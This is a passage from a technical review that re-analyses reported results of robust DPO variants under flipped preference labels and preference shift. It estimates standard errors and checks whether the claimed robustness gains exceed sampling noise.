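| Dr. DPO | Pythia-2.8B | Anthropic HH | 0, 40% | GPT-4 | Unknown | Unknown |
| DPO-PRO | Phi-3-mini | UltraFeedback | 0, 30, 60% | GPT-4o-mini | Unknown | Unknown |
| DPO-PRO | Llama 3 8B | Public-health commands | 0, 30% | GPT-4o-mini | 190 or fewer | Unknown |
| ROPO | Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback, Alpaca Comparison, TL;DR | 0, 20, 40% | GPT-4 | 805 (500 for TL;DR) | Unknown |
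| rDPO | GPT-2 Large, Llama-2-7B | Anthropic HH | None | Llama-2-13B-chat, GPT-4 | Unknown | Unknown |
| cDPO | Zephyr-7B | GAIR, UltraFeedback, SHP | 0 to 75% | GPT-4 | 80, two turns each | 4 |
| CNRPO | Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback | 30, 50% | GPT-4 | 150 | Unknown |

"Unknown" means that the paper gives no figure. Only Devanathan and colleagues average several training runs, and they do not report the spread. Where the number of prompts is unknown, we cannot calculate a standard error, but we can calculate how many prompts the result would have needed to be significant at the 5% level. The papers report totals rather than individual verdicts, so the standard errors below treat all win rates as independent. They also exclude variation between training runs.

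### Scores that rise with noise

Wu and colleagues report the following win rates, in percent, for Dr. DPO and three competing methods against the preferred answers in the HH dataset.

| Method | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flips | Preference accuracy, no flips | Preference accuracy, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.36 | 49.00 | 63.63 | 55.23 |
| cDPO | 51.46 | 45.68 | 63.48 | 55.31 |
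| rDPO | 52.15 | 53.54 | 64.37 | 57.11 |
| Dr. DPO | 56.67 | 61.65 | 66.22 | 58.83 |

Dr. DPO's win rate is 2.3 points higher than DPO's on the original labels and 12.7 points higher with 40% of labels flipped, so its robustness gain is 10.3 points. The paper gives the second lead as 25.81%, which is the increase relative to DPO's win rate. A robustness gain of this size would be statistically significant with about 350 test prompts, and the 12.7-point lead would be significant with about 120.

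With 40% of labels flipped, DPO's win rate fell by 5.4 points and Dr. DPO's rose by 5.0, which gives Dr. DPO a robustness gain of 10.4 points. A variant whose win rate did not change would have a gain of only 5.4. Dr. DPO's preference accuracy fell by 7.4 points, compared with 8.4 for DPO, so its robustness gain on that measure is 1.0 point, about a tenth of the win-rate figure. rDPO's gain in preference accuracy is slightly larger, at 1.1 points.

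The two measures can diverge because they test different abilities. Preference accuracy measures how often the model ranks two existing answers in the same order as the HH labels, while the win rate depends on how GPT-4 judges new answers that the model writes. Flipped labels weaken the training signal, and a weaker signal may do less damage to the model's writing. GPT-4 may also rate something lower that the HH labellers rewarded. The rise could also be due to chance, since a 5-point rise would need about 750 prompts to be statistically significant and might not appear in a second training run. Under any of these explanations, the extra 5 points would not be evidence of robustness to wrong labels.

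In a second set of win rates from the same paper, at a temperature of 0.7, adding noise moved Dr. DPO from 53.62% to 56.71% and DPO from 48.30% to 48.49%. Dr. DPO's lead under noise is still 8.2 points, but the robustness gain drops to 2.9 points, which would need about 4,500 prompts to be significant. The noise did DPO no measurable harm at this temperature, so a robust method had nothing to prevent. Wu and colleagues describe 0.7 as GPT-4's temperature, though it could be the temperature of the trained models. In either case, a change unrelated to training removed most of the gain.

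Dr. DPO's lead on the original labels is also small compared with the effect of tuning. Wu and colleagues tried DPO with other measures of distance from the reference model in place of KL divergence. With one of these, changing $\beta$ raised the win rate from 41.17% to 58.45%, above Dr. DPO's 56.67%. The 58.45% is probably somewhat lucky, since it is the best of several attempts, but win rates on HH can clearly change a lot without any protection against flipped labels. In the paper's head-to-head test on MT-Bench, Dr. DPO was the only method to beat DPO both with and without flips, but with 80 questions, only a lead of about 16 points would be reliably detectable. The paper reports two further leads, 4.6 points with Llama-2-13B and up to 24.6 points on summaries of Reddit posts, without any flip rate, so they have no bearing on robustness.

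The rise was far larger in the public-health experiment by Kim and colleagues. ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit, sends health messages to mothers by phone, and its staff can make only a limited number of personal calls each week. The language model turns a command, such as prioritizing young, low-income mothers, into a formula that scores each mother. A planning algorithm then uses the formula to allocate simulated calls. GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the training labels, judges whether this allocation fits the command better than one produced by a formula from the training data.

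| Method | Win rate, no noise | Win rate, 30% noise |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| DPO-PRO | 35.3 | 63.9 |

DPO-PRO's win rate rises 28.6 points when the labels get worse, and its robustness gain of 38.6 points is the largest in any of these papers. The dataset's 9,500 preference pairs come from only 190 commands, with 50 pairs each. If the test used all 190 commands, the standard error of the robustness gain is 7 points and the gain is far beyond sampling noise, but the models had trained on the test commands. If the test used only a held-out tenth, or 19 commands, the standard error is 22 points and the gain is not significant.

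Without noise, DPO-PRO lost to DPO by almost 20 points, very unlike its results on UltraFeedback. It is unclear why a method designed for noisy labels would need noise to work. GPT-4o-mini's own labels may have been so unreliable that learning less from them helped, or one of the training runs may have gone badly. Repeating the noise-free run a few times would be an easy way to find out. Until someone does, the experiment is better evidence of instability than of robustness.

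Devanathan and colleagues ran into a related problem when noise had no visible effect. They trained Zephyr-7B on GAIR, a set of 5,240 chatbot conversations labeled separately by people and by GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4 then scored the model's MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10.

| Flipped labels | DPO, human labels | cDPO, human labels | DPO, GPT-4-Turbo labels | cDPO, GPT-4-Turbo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
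| 0% | 6.72 | 6.72 | 6.99 | 6.99 |
| 5% | 6.76 | 6.56 | 6.96 | 6.73 |
| 25% | 6.73 | 6.28 | 7.01 | 6.31 |
| 50% | 6.70 | 6.34 | 7.08 | 6.37 |
| 75% | 6.58 | 5.38 | 6.98 | 5.46 |

The model scored 6.75 on MT-Bench before preference training. DPO's best score came when 50% of the labels were flipped, which leaves no information in them. DPO did learn its labels, since its training loss on the unflipped GPT-4-Turbo data fell to 0.018, close to perfect memorization, but what it learned made little difference to the MT-Bench score. If the scores of individual questions have a standard deviation of 2, an 80-question average has a standard error of 0.22, and DPO's scores within each set of labels differ by less than that.

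On GAIR, label noise barely lowered DPO's score, so no variant could have shown a benefit over DPO through a smaller drop. With UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs, DPO's score on the same benchmark fell steadily, from 7.23 on the original labels to 6.40 with 50% of labels flipped and 5.93 with 75% flipped.

### Flip rates above one half

The main test of DPO-PRO is Kim and colleagues' experiment on UltraFeedback. They treated the preference probabilities from a reward model, Eurus-7B, as the truth and mixed each one with the probability of the opposite preference. The same reward model scored the trained models' answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged them separately. Each cell below gives the win rate under the reward model first and under GPT-4o-mini second.

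| Method | No noise | $\alpha = 0.3$ | $\alpha = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.80 / 43.77 | 28.23 / 36.19 | 21.77 / 26.97 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.40 / 44.85 | 29.14 / 38.84 | 21.36 / 25.51 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 32.56 / 43.24 | 27.76 / 35.17 | 22.02 / 28.75 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.03$ | 31.31 / 41.71 | 27.70 / 33.33 | 23.21 / 28.98 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 27.20 / 40.33 | 27.04 / 33.54 | 24.06 / 27.97 |

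At noise level $\alpha = 0.6$, every version of DPO-PRO beats DPO on both the reward-model and LLM-judge measures. With the judge, the best version leads by 2.0 points, 28.98% to 26.97%. At $\alpha = 0.3$, every version trails DPO on both measures, by up to 2.9 points with the judge. Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO wins on the reward-model metrics at all noise levels, but their table shows DPO and Dr. DPO ahead at $\alpha = 0.3$. Without noise, DPO-PRO leads by 2.8 points with the reward model at its best setting, but DPO leads by 0.5 points with the judge.

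So the case for DPO-PRO depends on the noisiest condition, the one whose labels favour the wrong answers and reward learning less. If $q^*$ is the true preference probability, the training label is $q_\alpha = (1-\alpha)q^* + \alpha(1-q^*)$, which one can rewrite as

$$q_\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\alpha)\big(q^* - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, each preference keeps its direction but only 40% of its distance from 50%, so a 90% preference becomes 66%. With $\alpha = 0.6$, that distance is multiplied by -0.2, which reverses the preference, so 90% becomes 42%.

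DPO-PRO at $\rho = 0.1$ should ignore such labels altogether. If the range of preference probabilities that it allows around a label includes 50%, the safest prediction is 50%, which is what the model predicts before training. That happens whenever

$$\big|q - \tfrac{1}{2}\big| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}}$$

For $\rho = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 0.15. At $\alpha = 0.6$, no label is more than 0.1 away from one half, so an ideally trained DPO-PRO learns nothing from any pair in the dataset. At $\rho = 0.03$, it learns nothing from pairs with a true preference between 7% and 93%. DPO-PRO's win rate of 27.97% at $\rho = 0.1$ should then be about the same as the model's before preference training, and DPO's 26.97% would mean that the misleading labels lowered its win rate by roughly a point. The paper doesn't report a win rate for the model before preference training, which is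 the obvious control. If that model also beat DPO at $\alpha = 0.6$, DPO-PRO's higher win rate there would not be evidence of robust learning.

The proofs for two other robust methods, rDPO and ROPO, exclude this case by assuming that fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Beyond that point, random flips are indistinguishable from a population with the opposite preferences. A developer who knew that 60% of the labels were wrong would swap them all and have a dataset with 40% noise. Most labels are also wrong in the 75% condition of Devanathan and colleagues' study, where the UltraFeedback model's score fell, as expected, from 6.75 to 5.93.

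Even taken at face value, DPO-PRO's 2.0-point lead would need about 3,800 prompts to be significant, and it is the best result from three settings. The version of UltraFeedback that Devanathan and colleagues used has 2,000 held-out prompts. If Kim and colleagues judged that many, the lead is 1.4 standard errors. At $\alpha = 0.3$, where most labels are still right, the judged robustness gains for the three settings are -0.5, -0.8 and 0.8 points, which show no sign of a gain or a loss.

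The Dr. DPO figures in the table do not count as a replication of Wu and colleagues' result. In their appendix, Kim and colleagues define this baseline as $\beta' \log \mathbb{E}[e^{\ell/\beta'}]$, whereas Dr. DPO is $-\beta' \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-\ell/\beta'}]$. Without the minus signs, the loss gives more weight to high-loss pairs, as KLDPO does. If the code matches the formula in the appendix, the experiment tested nearly the opposite of Dr. DPO.

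### Where the gains are large enough to measure

Liang and colleagues provide the most useful data because the prompt counts are known, the flip rates are below one half, and every method has a noise-free condition. They trained two models on three datasets. Alpaca Comparison contains 52,000 instructions, and TL;DR contains Reddit posts to summarize. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with those of text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval, and with the preferred summaries on TL;DR. The table below gives win rates at flip rates of 0, 20 and 40%, with the standard error in brackets in the last column.

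| Model and training data | DPO | ROPO | Robustness gain at 20% | Robustness gain at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6, 86.2, 82.7 | 91.1, 88.6, 87.7 | 2.0 | 4.6 (2.3) |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8, 68.3, 65.8 | 75.4, 76.3, 74.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 (3.2) |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.0, 56.8, 49.6 | 79.0, 77.8, 75.8 | 5.0 | 10.2 (4.1) |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5, 56.2, 54.0 | 68.9, 69.4, 66.7 | 4.9 | 4.2 (3.4) |
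| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1, 46.1, 44.7 | 55.9, 54.4, 54.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 (3.5) |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.8, 42.4, 35.2 | 78.8, 78.0, 79.2 | 13.6 | 22.0 (4.0) |

ROPO's lead at 40% flips exceeds sampling noise in all six tests. The smallest lead is 5.0 points, with a standard error of 1.8. But ROPO was already ahead by 5 to 22 points on the original labels in five of the tests, and the robustness gain is much less certain. It is clear on TL;DR, borderline for Mistral on UltraFeedback, and within sampling noise in the other three.

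AlpacaEval had little chance of showing a larger robustness gain. DPO lost only 4 to 8 points there with 40% of labels flipped, so a method that lost nothing would have gained 4 to 8 points over it. The minimum detectable gain is 7 to 10 points, so the benchmark could easily fail to detect even a perfectly robust method's gain. On TL;DR, DPO lost 13 and 22 points, and even 500 prompts were enough to detect a robustness gain.

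The four AlpacaEval results look stronger together than separately. Their average robustness gain is 4.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 if the results are treated as independent. That standard error is rough because the results share prompts, but all four gains are positive, and the average is unlikely to be due to sampling noise alone.

For one of the four, Mistral on UltraFeedback, Liang and colleagues took the noise-free DPO win rate of 90.60% from the published score of Zephyr-7B-β instead of training the model themselves. The drop to 82.67% therefore includes any difference between the two teams' training recipes. If their own run had scored 88%, the robustness gain would be 2.0 points instead of 4.6.

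On TL;DR, the question is what produced the gain, as sampling noise is no longer the concern. Besides changing the loss, ROPO filters the data and then adds pairs that rank an original answer above one of the model's own. The labels on these pairs are not flipped, so ROPO trains partly on extra data without artificial noise, which DPO does not use. ROPO also benefits from longer training. After one epoch with 20% of labels flipped, it led DPO by 12 points with Mistral and 16 with Llama-2. In the main results, where ROPO trained for more epochs, the leads are 21 and 36 points. Extra training did not improve DPO, and Liang and colleagues fairly report its better, earlier score.

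The ROPO paper tests the method's components separately only on UltraFeedback with Mistral, not on TL;DR, where a breakdown would matter most. With 40% of labels flipped, the new loss alone had a win rate of 86.34%. Adding the filter raised this to 88.07%, and then adding the new pairs lowered it to 87.70%. The loss alone beats DPO by 3.7 points, about two standard errors. The filter adds 1.7 points, only one standard error, so the data don't support the paper's conclusion that filtering is the most effective component.

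### rDPO and cDPO across the studies

The two oldest corrections appear as baselines in several papers by researchers with no stake in making them look good. Chowdhury and colleagues' test of rDPO with LLM judges provides little evidence about robustness. They trained on the original HH labels, assuming a flip rate of 10%, and reported improvements over the model before preference training. For Llama-2-7B, judged by GPT-4, the improvements were 45.8% with DPO, 39.2% with cDPO and 51.2% with rDPO. For the smaller GPT-2 Large, judged by Llama-2-13B-chat, they were 22.2%, 18.3% and 24.3%.

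The paper does not give the starting win rates or say whether the reported gains are relative improvements or percentage points. If they are relative, rDPO's win rate with Llama-2 was 3.7% higher than DPO's, or about 2 points if DPO won half the time. If they are points, rDPO led by 5.4. The researchers also chose the 10% setting from four values by preference accuracy on part of the test set, and used the value that suited rDPO for cDPO as well.

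The film-review test in the rDPO paper, with 40% of preference labels flipped, scores reviews from 0 to 1 with a sentiment classifier instead of an LLM judge. After 1,000 training steps, DPO averaged 0.88 and rDPO averaged 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 0.32 across reviews, so fewer than a hundred reviews would be enough to detect this gap reliably. However, the gain depends on when training stops, since DPO scored 0.93 after 200 steps and 0.72 after 400.

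In Liang and colleagues' experiments, rDPO trails DPO in all six tests on the original labels and leads in all six at 40% flips.

| Model and training data | rDPO minus DPO, no flips | rDPO minus DPO, 40% flips | cDPO minus DPO, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | -3.6 | 0.6 | -23.8 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | -1.4 | 0.5 | -3.7 |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | -0.6 | 3.0 | -0.2 |
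| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | -2.7 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | -1.3 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | -2.0 | 10.8 | 7.8 |

Most of these differences are small, but the pattern matches what the theory predicts. Wu and colleagues' results on HH also fit it, with rDPO trailing DPO by 2.2 points without flipped labels and leading by 4.5 with them. Some of the robustness gain comes from rDPO trailing DPO on the original labels, which is partly avoidable because rDPO is identical to DPO when the assumed flip rate is zero. Liang and colleagues also tuned the assumed flip rate separately for each noise level, which gave rDPO more attempts than DPO.

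The evidence on cDPO is mostly negative. Devanathan and colleagues compared it with DPO at four flip rates on each of four label sets: GAIR's two sets, UltraFeedback, and SHP, which contains Reddit answers with reader votes. cDPO scored lower in 15 of the 16 comparisons. Tuning $\beta$ changed the gap considerably. With human GAIR labels and 5% flips, cDPO was 0.20 points behind before tuning and 0.015 behind afterwards, so "no better than DPO" is a safer conclusion than "worse". Tuning also raised DPO's score on the unflipped labels by 0.46, more than any flip rate tested on GAIR lowered it.

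Liang and colleagues' cDPO results range from 24 points behind DPO to 8 points ahead. Their appendix prints the cDPO loss with its two weights swapped, so that the reversed label counts for more than the given one. Code that followed this formula would train the model to favor the response labeled as worse. Most of cDPO's scores are too close to DPO's for that to have happened in every experiment, and the error may be only a typo in the paper, but the 24-point deficit is somewhat suspect.

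Systematic errors produce another ranking. Afzali and colleagues built training sets in which 30% or 50% of the labels favoured much longer answers, and had GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers with those of the supervised model from before preference training. At 30%, DPO won 36.2% of comparisons, CNRPO 48.9% and rDPO 57.0%. At 50%, the figures were 35.5%, 46.2% and 58.3%. CNRPO's leads over DPO are 12.8 and 10.7 points, with standard errors of about 5.7, so only the first is significant. (The number of verdicts can't have been exactly 150 throughout, because 36.17% is not a possible win rate on 150 prompts, even with ties.)

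rDPO won by this measure, although it has no defence against systematic errors. It also wrote the longest answers, averaging 472 tokens at 50% noise compared with 352 for CNRPO. It may have won because it learned the unwanted preference for length better than any other method and the judge shares that preference. Length is not the whole explanation, since cDPO's answers were about as short as CNRPO's but won far less often. Still, if the judge might share the error in the labels, a high win rate could mean either that a method resisted the error or that it learned it. There was also no run on clean labels, so a robustness gain can't be calculated.

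### The gains against sampling noise

The table groups the results by whether the robustness gain exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Standard errors are in brackets, and the flip rate is 40% unless the row says otherwise. A correction for multiple comparisons across the twelve ROPO and rDPO gains that have standard errors would leave only the two Llama-2 results on TL;DR significant.

| Robustness gain | Method and test | Lead over DPO under noise | Size of robustness gain | Remarks |
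|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above sampling noise | ROPO, Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 44.0 (2.8) | 22.0 (4.0) | ROPO also adds unflipped pairs |
| Above sampling noise | rDPO, Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 10.8 (3.1) | 12.8 (4.4) | Flip rate tuned at each noise level |
| Above sampling noise | ROPO, Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 26.2 (2.9) | 10.2 (4.1) | ROPO also adds unflipped pairs |
| Above sampling noise | ROPO, Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 5.0 (1.8) | 4.6 (2.3) | Borderline, with a borrowed DPO baseline |
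| Below sampling noise | ROPO, Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 9.8 (2.5) | 5.0 (3.5) | Lead is significant |
| Below sampling noise | ROPO, Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 12.7 (2.4) | 4.2 (3.4) | Lead is significant |
| Below sampling noise | ROPO, Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 8.2 (2.3) | 2.6 (3.2) | Lead is significant |
| Below sampling noise | rDPO, the other five tests beside ROPO | 0.5 to 5.2 (1.9 to 3.2) | 1.9 to 6.5 (2.4 to 4.4) | All five gains are positive |
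| Not assessable | Dr. DPO, HH, main result | 12.7 | 10.3 | Significant only with about 350 prompts or more |
| Not assessable | Dr. DPO, HH, temperature 0.7 | 8.2 | 2.9 | Significant only with about 4,500 prompts or more |
| Not assessable | rDPO, HH, Pythia-2.8B | 4.5 | 6.8 | Significant only with about 840 prompts or more |
| Not assessable | DPO-PRO, UltraFeedback, 30% | -2.9 to -1.0 | -0.8 to 0.8 | Unknown number of prompts |
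| Not assessable | DPO-PRO, UltraFeedback, 60% | 1.0 to 2.0 | 2.3 to 4.4 | Labels point the wrong way on average |
| Not assessable | DPO-PRO, public health, 30% | 18.9 | 38.6 | Standard error of the gain anywhere from 7 to 22 or more |
| Not assessable | CNRPO, length-biased labels, 30% | 12.8 (5.7) | None | No run on clean labels |
| Not assessable | rDPO, length-biased labels, 30% | 20.8 (5.6) | None | No run on clean labels |
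| Not assessable | rDPO, HH, original labels | None | None | No added noise |
| Not assessable | cDPO, MT-Bench scores, 5 to 75% | Negative in 15 of 16 tests | Same as the lead | No spread between questions or runs |

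## Preference-shift experiments scored without an LLM judge

The main papers on preference shift measure success with reward functions, preference accuracy or benchmarks with fixed answers, rather than with an LLM judge. These papers are about users with different standards, while a judge that simply picks the better of two answers applies one standard throughout.

### Known targets and worst-off groups

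Experimenters can train a model on labels from one reward function and score its answers with another, so they know exactly how far the preferences have shifted. They can measure preference accuracy in a similar way on existing pairs of answers. Benchmarks with fixed answers can show whether preference training damaged other abilities, though they contain no preferences.

Scoring each group separately can also show whose preferences a model predicts poorly. Suppose 90% of users belong to one group and 10% to another. A model that predicts 90% of the first group's preferences and 40% of the second's has an average accuracy of 85%, the same as a model that predicts 85% in both groups. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group, is 40% for the first model and 85% for the second. A model's average accuracy can't fall below its worst-group accuracy under any mix of the same groups.

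Worst-group accuracy can fall if the makeup of a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) tested this on image classifiers. One competing method had slightly better worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the original data, but its performance dropped by about 35% when the makeup of the smallest group changed.

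### Training on fear and testing on anger

Xu and colleagues tested WDPO and KLDPO with GPT-2, a small early language model, on a dataset of short social-media texts labeled by emotion. The model completed the first four tokens of each text, and a classifier scored the result for anger and fear. The reward was a mixture:

$$r_\alpha = \alpha\, r_{\text{anger}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{fear}}$$

The training labels used $\alpha = 0.1$, so they mostly rewarded fear. At test time, the researchers raised $\alpha$ to reward anger instead. DPO's score fell steeply, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed nearly level and beat DPO under shift. The paper presents these results as graphs without numerical values, so we can't calculate a robustness gain.

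For this kind of mixture, a model's average score is a straight line in $\alpha$, from its average fear score at $\alpha = 0$ to its average anger score at $\alpha = 1$. A level line may mean only that the model learned less about fear. If one model averages 0.9 for fear and 0.1 for anger, and another averages 0.6 and 0.5, then between $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$ the first drops from 0.82 to 0.18 and the second only from 0.59 to 0.51. The second is more robust but scores much lower on the original preferences. Xu and colleagues also tried a geometric mixture, $r_{\text{anger}}^{\alpha}\, r_{\text{fear}}^{1-\alpha}$, which gives a low score to texts that lack either emotion, and reported the same pattern.

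The effect looks smaller in a second paper. Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, ran the test with the same training weight and found that WDPO and KLDPO were only modestly more robust than DPO. Their own methods did better, so they had a reason to prefer finding a small gain, but they agree with Xu and colleagues that WDPO and KLDPO are more robust than DPO.

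Xu and colleagues' next test used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers on 19 objectives. They trained LLaMA-3.2-1B on three different mixtures, each an equal blend of two objectives, and scored the results on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and ArmoRM's overall score. KLDPO and WDPO, the robust variants of DPO, beat it on all five scores for every mixture. One mixture combined correctness and helpfulness, so the robust variants also beat DPO on objectives they had trained on. The results therefore show that they performed better than DPO in this test, but not necessarily that they are more robust.

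### Four kinds of shift

Jian and Yang used the same emotion data in *TPO*, but measured preference accuracy instead of the reward of new text. Their method, also called TPO, combines three defences. It penalizes large preference margins, perturbs the numerical representation of each prompt in the direction that raises the loss, and gives more weight to groups with high losses. The tests cover four kinds of shift:

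- **Group shift:** six groups of similar texts, which make up between 3% and 40% of the training data, have equal shares in the test data.
- **Prompt shift:** a synonym replaces at most one word in each prompt.
- **Preference shift:** the weight on anger rises from 0.2 to 0.8.
- **Combined shift:** all three changes happen together.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. The "shifted" columns average the four kinds of shift.

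| Model | Method | Average, no shift | Average, shifted | Worst group, no shift | Worst group, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DPO | 86.9 | 82.6 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Dr. DPO | 84.8 | 82.0 | 81.4 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | WDPO | 84.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | TPO | 87.0 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 81.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | DPO | 88.8 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 83.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Dr. DPO | 84.2 | 84.2 | 81.0 | 79.7 |
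| LLaMA-3.2-1B | WDPO | 87.5 | 86.8 | 84.2 | 81.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | TPO | 90.6 | 88.7 | 87.6 | 83.7 |

Worst-group accuracy adds information that the average doesn't capture. On Qwen without any shift, DPO beats WDPO by 2.0 points on average but trails it by 6.3 points in the worst group.

The worst-group figures are also much noisier. If the unshifted test set had 2,000 pairs, the smallest group would have 60, and an accuracy near 80% would have a standard error of 5 points. Taking the minimum biases the figure downward. If a model's true accuracy is the same on six groups and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the lowest will be about 2.5 points too low on average. A clustering algorithm formed these groups by text similarity, so the worst group is a type of text rather than a neglected group of users.

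TPO has the highest average accuracy in every condition, but it often leads without a shift too. Jian and Yang also compared TPO with DPO on two larger models, which gives four robustness gains on each measure (calculated from unrounded scores).

| Model | TPO's lead in average accuracy, no shift | Same, shifted | Robustness gain, average | Robustness gain, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 | -2.6 |
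| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.8 | 1.1 | -0.7 | -0.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 5.2 | -0.1 | 0.2 |

TPO seems to make the Qwen models more robust on average, while it makes the LLaMA models more accurate but not more robust. Some of its general lead may come from tuning, since the search ranges for its settings allow 640 combinations. However, Jian and Yang chose among these using separate validation data.

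The shifts were also fairly mild. DPO lost only 3.9 points on Qwen and 1.8 on LLaMA-3.2-1B when the weight moved from mostly fear to mostly anger. Fear and anger are both negative emotions, so a model that has learned to avoid cheerful texts may get many pairs right under either preference. The small drops left little room for a robustness gain, as with AlpacaEval in the label-noise tests.

### Rankings that change with the model and the test

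Whether WDPO beats DPO under shift depends on the model. In average accuracy, WDPO leads by 1.4 points on Qwen2.5-0.5B and trails by 0.8 on LLaMA-3.2-1B. In the worst group, it leads by 3.4 points on Qwen and trails by 1.3 on LLaMA. The LLaMA differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, so WDPO may be about equal to DPO there. But Xu and colleagues' claim that WDPO is consistently better under shift does not hold in this test.

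Dr. DPO has lower average accuracy than DPO on both models, with and without a shift, so a user would be better off with DPO. Its robustness gains are still positive, at 1.4 points on Qwen and 1.2 on LLaMA, because its accuracy starts lower and falls less under the shift. Dr. DPO discounts high-loss pairs, which may hurt accuracy when the labels are right. In a separate test by Jian and Yang, it did well when an attacker had flipped the labels on a small share of the clearest pairs.

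The order changes again on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks covering mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. With LLaMA-3.2-1B, Dr. DPO has the highest average at 28.95%, followed by TPO at 28.77%, DPO at 28.30% and WDPO at 28.00%. The four methods are nearly tied, with less than one percentage point between the highest and lowest averages.

### Robustness to new prompts

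*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) presents a robust version of DPO based on total variation distance, the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into another. In each training batch, the method moves a share $\rho$ of the total weight from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest. With eight pairs and $\rho = 0.4$, the highest-loss pair's weight rises from 12.5% to 52.5%, and the three lowest-loss pairs get none.

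They trained on 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection and measured preference accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection. They also measured it on HHH Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and on pairs of MT-Bench answers.

| Model | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | DPO | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
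| Gemma-2B | Robust, $\rho = 0.4$ | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| Gemma-2B | Robust, $\rho = 0.8$ | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| Gemma-2B | Robust, $\rho = 1.0$ | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 69.5 | 75.5 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Robust, $\rho = 0.4$ | 71.5 | 80.6 | 72.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Robust, $\rho = 0.8$ | 72.1 | 79.6 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Robust, $\rho = 1.0$ | 69.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

The robust method also raises accuracy on the familiar data. With Gemma at $\rho = 0.8$, it improves on DPO by 3.5 points on that data, more than on either new dataset, so its robustness gains are -2.1 and -1.1 points. With Mistral, the robustness gains are 1.5 and 2.8 points.

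The HHH test is also small. Mistral's scores on it are all consistent with a test of 216 pairs, which would give each score a standard error of about 3 points. Mistral's largest lead in the six settings, 5.1 points at $\rho = 0.4$, would then be only 1.3 standard errors if the errors are independent, even before accounting for its selection as the largest of six. The paper reports an error of 0.1 points for DPO's HHH score with Gemma, which is far too small to include variation from the choice of test pairs.

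Another problem is that Mandal and colleagues' scoring rule measures more than learned preferences. On RewardBench, a further collection of pairs, they count a pair as correct if the trained model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. They use the raw probability, whereas DPO's implicit reward measures it relative to the reference model's. Every extra token lowers an answer's raw probability, so the rule tends to favour short answers. Under this rule, plain DPO got 6% of the pairs right on one safety subset, far below the 50% expected from guessing, though answer length may not be the cause.

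### Plain DPO in two papers

Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.1-8B with plain DPO and tested it on the Open LLM Leaderboard, as did Jian and Yang. The table shows their scores in percent, using $\tau = 0.01$ for KLDPO and the setting that did best on instruction following for TPO.

| Benchmark | DPO, Xu and colleagues | KLDPO, Xu and colleagues | DPO, Jian and Yang | TPO, Jian and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
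| IFEval (instruction following) | 62 | 75 | 75.4 | 79.6 |
| MATH (hard problems) | 3 | 22 | 19.5 | 20.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 33 | 37 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50 | 51 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 29 | 31 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 44 | 36 | 38.0 | 38.0 |

KLDPO scores within 2.5 points of Jian and Yang's plain DPO on all six benchmarks. It leads Xu and colleagues' baseline by 13 points on IFEval, but that lead disappears against Jian and Yang's baseline. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the two baselines differ by more than four standard errors, which is too much to be sampling noise.

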